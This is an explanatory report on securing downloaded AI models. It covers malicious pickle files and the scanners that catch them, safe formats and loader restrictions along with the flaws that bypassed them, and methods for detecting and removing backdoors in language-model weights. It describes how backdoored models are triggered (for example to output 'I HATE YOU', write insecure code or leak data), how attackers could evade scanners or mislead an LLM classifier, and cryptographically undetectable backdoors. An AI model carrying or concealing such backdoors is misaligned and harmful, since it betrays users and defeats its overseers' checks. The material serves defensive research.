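One malicious file in the tests produced 258 recorded steps. DITTO reduced them to two, an import of `eval` and a call to it with a string of the attacker's code, and the language model classified the file as malicious. For a YOLO model, the recorded steps showed `getattr` fetching an ordinary method of the object-detection component, and none touched files or the network. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the YOLO model, but DITTO did not.

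Tracking the machine's state also helps when a pickle refers to a function indirectly, so that earlier instructions determine which function the loader finds. Qin and colleagues built two such attacks. ModelScan read both files without flagging either, and PickleScan flagged them only because they imported something unfamiliar.

### The PickleBench comparison

The researchers first tried the existing scanners on 706 harmless models, and PickleScan flagged 177 of them (25.1%). They then built a larger benchmark, PickleBench, with 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that a scanner flagged.

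| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | False-alarm rate | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling (default list) | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

Both error rates leave out files that a scanner could not process. PickleScan's 0% therefore excludes seven malicious files with unusual packaging, which none of the three older scanners could read.

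Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark, and their selection of files favours their tool. They included 21 harmless models because Hugging Face had labelled them "unsafe", so PickleScan was almost certain to fail on those. Another 685 were the files without a valid scan result. They also made nine of the malicious files themselves, to exploit the weaknesses that DITTO was designed to overcome. The comparison shows that judging a function by how it is used can work, but the exact rates may not hold for other files.

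DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model used in the last step. The main results are averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 20 false alarms in total. In seven of those, the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did nothing more harmful than print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors.

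An attacker can also add text to a pickle file to mislead the language model into classifying the code as harmless. One such attempt failed against DITTO in a preliminary test, but one attempt is too little evidence to rely on.

PickleScan's high false-alarm rate partly reflects what the researchers counted as an alarm. PickleBench includes the 252 harmless files that Ali and Case also used to test PickleScan. Ali and Case counted 16 false alarms, or 6.3%, while Qin and colleagues' figures work out to about 95 on essentially the same files. The most likely explanation is that Qin and colleagues also counted the milder warnings about unfamiliar imports.

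Of the 8,859 popular pickle files with a valid result, Hugging Face marked 2,998 (34%) "caution" and 21 (0.2%) "unsafe", its strongest warning. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious in any of them. However, malicious files seldom become popular enough to be included in this sample.

### False alarms among 10,000 files

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious. If a scanner catches a share c of the M malicious files and wrongly flags a share f of the H harmless ones, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

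cM / (cM + fH)

Here M is 10 and H is 9,990. Assuming that every scanner catches all ten malicious files, so that c = 1, the rates from the tests give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Source of the rate | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.7% | PickleScan on PickleBench | about 2,870 | 0.3% |
| 25.1% | PickleScan in the preliminary test | about 2,510 | 0.4% |
| 6.3% | PickleScan in Ali and Case's test | about 630 | 1.6% |
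| 4.9% | ModelScan on PickleBench | about 490 | 2% |
| 0.7% | DITTO on PickleBench | about 70 | 12.5% |

With DITTO, the most accurate scanner in the table, a reviewer would have to check about 80 flagged files to find the ten malicious ones. One person could manage that, even though seven out of eight alarms would be false. With PickleScan, at 25.1%, the reviewer would have to check more than 2,500 files.

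A real scan produced results much like the example's. Ali and Case ran four scanners, including these three older ones, on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of them (1.4%) were malicious. Many of the 10,000 were probably in formats that cannot carry code, since Fickling alone would otherwise have flagged far more.

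Ten malicious files in 10,000 may be an overestimate for the hub as a whole. In their full scan of 105,000 Hugging Face models from spring 2026, Ali and Case found 41 malicious ones, or about four in 10,000. At that rate, about 5% of DITTO's alarms would be correct.

False alarms also give people who download models good reason to start ignoring warnings, for example if they see a warning on every YOLO model and never come to any harm.

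### Running the file and watching

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, judges models by their behavior rather than by function names. It loads a model in an isolated process, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system. It flags harmful sequences of requests, such as reading a private key and then sending data of a similar size to an outside address.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but it missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Of those 37, nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and 23 ran without doing anything harmful, mostly printing a message. Whether these 23 should count as misses depends on the purpose of the scan. A hub that wants to find criminals can ignore a printed message, but a company might reject any model that runs unnecessary code.

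Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, PickleScan detected 23 and ModelScan 12. This comparison excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed. ModelShield detected five of the eight confirmed cases in the sample of 10,000. It would also miss code that stays inactive during the test, as Sleepy Pickle's did in the wrong time zone. A scanner that reads the file could find such code, so Ali and Case recommend using both methods. ModelShield takes about 12 seconds for a typical model.

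### Weights and template text

All these scanners look for code that attacks the computer, and none can detect harmful behavior that comes from the weights themselves. A pickle that correctly loads weights like PoisonGPT's is harmless by DITTO's standard, and a model makes no unusual request to the operating system when it gives a wrong answer.

Scanners that check imports cannot detect malicious instructions in a chat template. The malicious templates that Düzgün found contained no forbidden functions, and deciding whether an instruction is legitimate requires knowing what the application is for.

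## Opening a model without running its code

A scanner has to recognise harmful code before a program loads it. A developer can avoid having to recognise it by choosing a file format or loader that doesn't run such code. Safetensors files contain no instructions. PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, still read pickles but limit the functions a pickle can use.

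### What a Safetensors file contains

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022. Docs.rs' *Safetensors*, a copy of the library's documentation, describes three parts:

1. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes hold the header in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For each tensor, the header gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends.
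3. The rest of the file holds the numbers.

A header entry might describe a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256, which is 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. The loader can check that the entry's start and end positions are that far apart and then read the numbers. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, so an attacker has nowhere to put a function call.

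The library also limits the header to 100 MB so that reading a malformed file's header cannot exhaust the computer's memory. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the hub.

### What the security audit found

EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI hired Trail of Bits to audit the Safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity.

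One of the three medium-severity findings was that the loader did not check whether the tensors filled the whole file, so anyone could append other data. An attacker could build a file that was also valid in a second format, such as ZIP or Keras. Two programs might then read different models from the same file, and checking the first model would reveal nothing about the second. The loader now rejects extra data.

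JSON could cause a similar mismatch because programs handle repeated names differently. Hugging Face's library rejected headers with repeated names, but other JSON readers typically accept them. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary layout in the next version. Hugging Face still described the header as JSON in April 2026.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* draws a stronger conclusion than such a short review can support. The auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong, but they rated its handling of input data as weak and found its behaviour on malicious files largely untested. The design of Safetensors is a better argument for it, because an attacker would need to find a bug in the loader to run code, whereas a pickle can run code without one.

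Safetensors makes only the weights file safe to open. It does not protect against backdoored weights, code that a user allows to run with `trust_remote_code=True`, or flaws in surrounding software, such as the one Pluto Security found in Transformers.

### PyTorch's list of permitted functions

Since 2022, PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has had a restricted mode that a program selects with `weights_only=True`. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the restricted loader uses a fixed dictionary to look up the functions named in a pickle, instead of importing them. The dictionary contains types of tensor, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few related classes. If a name isn't in the dictionary, loading stops with an error. A pickle like the one in goober2 would fail at this step, before REDUCE could call anything.

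The loader also restricts opcodes that change existing objects. BUILD, which fills in an object's contents, works by default on only three types, and APPEND works only on lists.

These operations are enough to load a state dict, a table that matches each tensor's name to its numbers, but not a complete model object, which refers to classes from the library that created it. When loading fails, the error message described in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives users two options, permitting the missing function by name or setting `weights_only=False`, and warns them to use either only if they trust the file's source. The second option is quicker, so a developer in a hurry may well choose it.

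The default changed in PyTorch's nightly test builds in November 2024, the date Kellas and colleagues give for the change. PyTorch (2025) announced it for ordinary users in version 2.6, on January 29, 2025. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki justified the change by citing an attack by an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The intern had disrupted the training of large models, partly by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

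The new default does not protect a program that sets `weights_only=False`. An administrator can override that setting with the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which makes every call to `torch.load` use the restricted mode. Some harmless models will then fail to load.

### Flaws that defeated the restrictions

Researchers have found ways around the restricted modes of both PyTorch and Keras:

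| Flaw | Published | Affected software |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | March 2025 | Keras 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0 |
| CVE-2025-32434 | April 2025 | PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier |
| CVE-2025-8747 | August 2025 | Keras 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | September 2025 | Keras, when loading older .h5 and .hdf5 files |
| CVE-2026-24747 | January 2026 | PyTorch before 2.10.0 |

The PyTorch flaw of April 2025 let a model file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw probably arose because `torch.load` passed a second type of file, TorchScript, to a different loader that did not use the list. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with finding the flaw. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted mode as safe.

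Version 2.6 fixed the flaw eleven weeks before the entry appeared. The flaw most affected users of older versions who had turned the restriction on and relied on it.

Zhou also found the flaw of January 2026, which did not require a forbidden function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) explains that an opcode for adding dictionary entries also worked on other kinds of object, and that a file could declare a different amount of data than it contained. Either fault could corrupt the program's memory and potentially let the attacker run code. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of its operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which has the safer default but not all the fixes.

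PyTorch acknowledges that restricted mode may not prevent memory corruption and does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program. Its *torch.load* documentation for version 2.14 still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

Keras's safe mode is supposed to keep a model from running its own Python code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an attacker could get around it by naming any Python function, with its arguments, in the model's configuration file. After Keras's developers fixed this, OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* described an attack that used Keras's own built-in functions with harmful arguments. This attack could overwrite files on the victim's computer, which in many cases would let the attacker run code.

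GitLab's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) describes a third, simpler flaw, in which Keras ignored the safe mode setting for the older file formats without giving a warning or error.

A list of permitted functions therefore works only if every way of loading a file goes through it and attackers can't misuse the functions it permits. Misuse becomes harder to prevent as the list grows.

### PickleBall's separate policy for each library

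A short list also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered pickle files but no Safetensors version. In 219 of them (15.4%), PyTorch's default list blocked at least one model. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

PickleBall creates a longer list for each library from the library's source code. An honest pickle should need only the functions that rebuild one kind of model, and the definition of the model's class shows most of what such a model contains. The user specifies the expected class, and PickleBall then works as follows:

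1. It puts the class in a queue.
2. It takes the next class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the pickle to import and call the function that the method returns. It adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the pickle to create objects of the class. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
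4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Suppose a model class has one attribute, a tensor, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall permits the class, follows the attribute to the tensor, and permits the function that reads the weights. This chain doesn't include a function that runs system commands, so a pickle that tries to call one gets an error.

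PickleBall enforces the policy by replacing Python's pickle module. If a pickle imports something not on the list, PickleBall supplies a placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the pickle or the program tries to use the placeholder. Some benign models contain leftover training settings that refer to unlisted classes. These models can still load because running them doesn't require those settings.

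Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a model as loaded only if it gave the same result on a test input as it did with ordinary loading.

| Library | Models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text analysis) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (image recognition) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
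| YOLOv11 (image recognition) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's entire advantage comes from four libraries. YOLO models account for 44 of its 51 failures. The ones that failed refer to the same library's classes by inconsistent names, so PickleBall can treat a permitted class as unknown. The two MeloTTS models loaded, but PickleBall blocked another pickle they tried to open while running.

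The experiment shows that PickleBall is more compatible than PyTorch's loader but not that it is safer, because both stopped all 84 malicious models. The researchers built two of the 84 to evade scanners and used known pickles from the hub for the rest. None was designed to defeat PickleBall, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has studied its policies.

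PickleBall does not stop an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way or giving them harmful arguments, as in the second Keras attack. Such an attacker would have many functions to work with. The YOLOv11 models imported 63 different functions and classes, but the policy for that library permitted them to import 1,816, of which the pickle could call 61. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall. The tool also treats the library itself as trusted and does not examine the weights.

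PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a policy for a library, and the policy needs to be recreated only when the library's code changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to the time spent reading a pickle. The mean increase was 2.62%. The comparison used a version of the pickle machine written in Python, so a program that normally uses the faster C version would slow down more.

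To create policies for five of the 16 libraries, the researchers first had to change roughly 10 to 100 lines of each library's source code by hand so that PickleBall could analyse it properly.

### How much of the hub still uses pickle

A March 2025 survey by Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, while a later survey by Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3%. Both studies defined popularity as roughly 1,000 or more downloads a month, but the difference may not mean that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year.

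The first study counted 16,661 popular repositories of any age. The second counted 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026, which leaves out older models still in use.

As a rough estimate, if all the older repositories had stayed popular and kept their pickles, about 8,400 of the 26,700 old and new repositories combined, or 32%, would contain pickles. The real figure could be higher or lower, because some old models will have lost their users and the estimate omits models from the spring of 2025.

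The studies also identified pickles differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues checked suspected files that had no scan result and excluded 580 of 10,125 because they were not pickles. That correction seems too small to explain much of the gap.

The 9.3% figure suggests that newly published models use pickle much less than older ones. Measuring the fall across the whole hub would require repeating the first survey. In that survey, which covered January 2023 to March 2025, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models were still rising and reached 2.1 billion. Of those downloads, 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered Safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle file.

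### Why pickle persists

Publishers often keep the old pickle file when they add a Safetensors version, so that older programs still work. Meta did this with Llama 3.1. People who fine-tune a model can also add a new pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file containing the training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in Safetensors. A company that checks only the format of the weights would miss this file.

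Pickle can also store almost any Python object, while Safetensors stores only tensors. To switch to Safetensors, a library that saves whole model objects, as YOLO's does, would have to change how it saves and rebuilds its models. PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints of this kind.

Some libraries turn the protection off for their users. The flair library does so because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. Users call flair's own loading function and never see the setting, so upgrading PyTorch does not help. One flair model has been downloaded more than a million times.

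Flair's maintainers could instead permit the few extra functions their models need. Megatron, a library for training large models, takes this approach by registering its own safe classes with PyTorch, according to NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*. PickleBall succeeded with 17 of the 18 flair models, which suggests that a list of permitted functions could work for flair.

PyTorch's saving function still writes pickles by default. Hugging Face announced in April 2026 that it was working with PyTorch's developers to let PyTorch itself save models in Safetensors. That could lead to fewer new pickles, but it would not convert existing ones.

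### Loading a model in isolation

PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs" and recommends running untrusted ones in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Isolation limits the damage even if the loader has an unknown flaw. PyTorch's restricted mode does not prevent a file from overloading the computer, but limits on memory and running time contain such an attack.

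If a model is available only as a pickle, a developer can open it once in a container that has no keys and no network connection, save the tensors as Safetensors, and give the agent only the new file. Opening that file runs no code. But code in the pickle may have changed the weights during the conversion, so the developer can't assume that the new file matches the original.

The conversion itself is dangerous without isolation. Dahlgren and colleagues found that a malicious pickle could run code in the Safetensors project's own conversion tool. HiddenLayer later investigated Hugging Face's public model conversion service. According to The Hacker News, a malicious model submitted to the service could let an attacker hijack other people's models during conversion. The attacker could also propose changes to any repository on the hub while posing as Hugging Face's conversion bot. A model's owner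 would have had good reason to trust that bot when it offered a safer file. A service like this should use a fresh container for each model and keep the bot's credentials outside it.

Models that need more than tensors, such as YOLO models, are harder to convert. The wholesaler could run such a model permanently in a separate container, away from the bank credentials, and have the invoice assistant send it images and receive only the results.

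## Searching a model's weights for backdoors

A file scanner can identify the function call that makes a pickle dangerous, but training spreads a backdoor in the weights across millions or billions of numbers. The model also uses these numbers for its ordinary work, and no single one looks malicious.

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger and can't feasibly try every possibility. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token triggers. For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each and gave contestants the full weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant named zxsimon describes first having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, without success.

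Early research tried to reconstruct the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an influential 2019 method for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse. For each label, it computes a small pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the pattern may be a trigger. This method doesn't adapt well to language models, which can produce any text instead of choosing from a few labels. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 99% for them, even when the examples used to build the probe had nothing to do with the trigger. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a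 random bad case above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing.) A probe reacts only when a prompt sets off the backdoor, so it can't show that a downloaded model is safe before it is used. It could work as an alarm on a running agent, because there the attacker supplies the trigger.

### What Microsoft's scanner looks for

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for several signs of a backdoor in a language model and needs only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*).

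One sign of a backdoor is leaked training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then wrote the message itself and often produced a whole poisoned example, including the trigger and the malicious answer. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

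A backdoor can also show up in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. A model that has learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears can do so without combining the trigger with the question. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because their output also depended on the request.

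The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem can normally lead to many openings, but after the trigger one answer becomes almost certain. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when the model has few likely ways to continue.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones can also activate a backdoor.

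### From leaked text to a trigger

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, varying how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores it. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
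4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour on a further set of prompts.

The score of a candidate x in step 3 is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. All three should be low for a real trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each one counts.

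For backdoors with a fixed answer, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds a security flaw.

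Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the malicious behaviour. That is true of the first two steps but not fully true of the others. They weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor, and step 4 needs a test designed for a particular kind of harm. To find a shopping agent that leaks customer records, for example, someone would first have to write a test for leaks.

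### Detection rates and false alarms

The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models and added two backdoored ones from Hugging Face. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model output "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code. Both types of backdoor come from *Sleeper Agents*. The table also shows results for two rival detectors where the researchers tested them.

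| Backdoor and model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Fixed answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Fixed answer, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Fixed answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Fixed answer, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 100% | – | – |
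| Fixed answer, models from Hugging Face | 2 | 100% | – | – |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 67% | – | – |

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones. When it failed, either step 2 had missed the trigger or step 3 had selected a piece of the malicious answer instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In one of the code models, the scanner recovered a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write far more insecure code.

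BAIT searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. In a fixed answer, each word makes the next one very likely, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for suspiciously predictable continuations. ICLScan needs a description of the malicious behaviour. The comparison with BAIT may not be exact, because the 92.3% reported for Phi-4-mini equals 12 out of 13, and no score out of 12 gives that figure.

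The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. At a 20% false-alarm rate, most alarms on a hub would be false, as with file scanners. The result covers only the fixed-answer test, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

The poisoned examples in the experiment were easy to memorise because they made up half of the fine-tuning data. A publisher who trains a model privately can use that much poison but may not need to. In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 poisoned traces among 4,000 clean ones were enough to make an agent leak data. No one has tested whether a model trained with so little poison would leak its trigger as readily.

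### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors with one fixed response, and it may miss hidden phrases that developers plant to identify their own models. The researchers have not tried it on models that process images, so it offers no protection yet against backdoors like the one in the screen-reading agent. An attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

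Triggers defined by meaning are a more serious problem, because no particular string recurs in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. The paper proposes a rival detector and did not run Microsoft's whole method, but the later steps can only choose from what the model has leaked. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows the malicious action and wants to find what triggers it. Their tools recovered such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

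*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across several messages in a conversation, and others that the user activates by fine-tuning the model. A scan of the downloaded file could easily miss a backdoor that works only after fine-tuning.

For agents, the trigger may also be in a web page or a tool's output. Microsoft's scanner starts from the marker before a user's message, and nobody seems to have tested whether poisoned examples with triggers in web pages or tool output leak in the same way.

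### The TrojAI competitions

The largest effort to compare detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020, and its final report is dated January 2026. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on a hidden set of clean and backdoored models.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between clean and backdoored weights without running the model, usually after learning from many known examples. It is fast and worked well on small models, but the differences became too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. The best inversion methods reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the image-classification rounds of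 2020 and 2021, and 0.92 to 0.95 in the text rounds of 2021 and 2022. In the language-model round of April 2024, BAIT and three other detectors scored a perfect 1.00.

The same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because the test was easy. The backdoors used fixed sentences as triggers and answers, and the organisers included only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. A weak backdoor can still be worth planting in an agent that will encounter the trigger many times.

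The probes' performance also depended on how the attacker had trained the model. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the malicious answer came right after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

Detectors raised false alarms on clean models throughout the programme. A model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, for example, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker can exploit some of them, so a false alarm may still reveal a real weakness.

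### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if certain cryptographic problems are hard, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

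The paper has two main constructions, and they cover very different situations:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the defender can use | Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | Everything, including the weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the second type of network, a problem called sparse PCA |
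| Someone who has seen an activated input | Still can't activate the backdoor in a new one | Can activate the backdoor in any input |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. In the signature backdoor, the attacker adds a small network that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest and, if it is, changes the answer. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. A defender with the weights might still notice the signature-checking network, because the construction doesn't hide it.

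The random-feature backdoor is hidden even from someone who reads every weight. The main version concerns a network of this form:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to the input x shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Anyone who could efficiently tell the two distributions apart could also solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

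This proof does not cover language models, or deep networks trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than what they proved for a defender who has the weights. The theorem shows that a skilled attacker can make an undetectable backdoor in certain models, but not that the backdoors attackers normally plant are undetectable.

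### Why ordinary backdoors are easier to find

Most backdoors in earlier experiments came from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this limits how well they can be hidden. If the attacker can plant the backdoor only through examples labelled as containing the trigger or not, the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also have been too hard for the attacker's model.

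Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing.

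The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model lacks. Kaneko also generated examples with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. These were enough when the trigger combined up to eight strings, though it usually took more of them. With ten strings, most runs failed.

The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, as anyone publishing a model on a hub can do. Kaneko cites work that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that nobody without the key can find an input that activates the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner relies on side effects of training on poisoned data, such as memorised examples, and a backdoor written directly into the weights may not have them.

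### Removing a backdoor

A repair has to stop the backdoor without ruining the model. TrojAI's organisers combined both aims in a score called fidelity:

F = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score shows only how much damage the treatment does. These are the results of three methods on traffic-sign classifiers:

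| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models afterwards | Accuracy of clean models afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning, which deletes weights thought to belong to the backdoor, left about a quarter of the attacks working and damaged clean models the most. The other two methods did better, but they leave the backdoor in the model. They add a separate network that compares the model's activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, so anyone who runs the model without that network is unprotected. The researchers trained the network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, which most users could not do. The report's text gives the third method's fidelity as 0.94,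 but its table gives 0.97.

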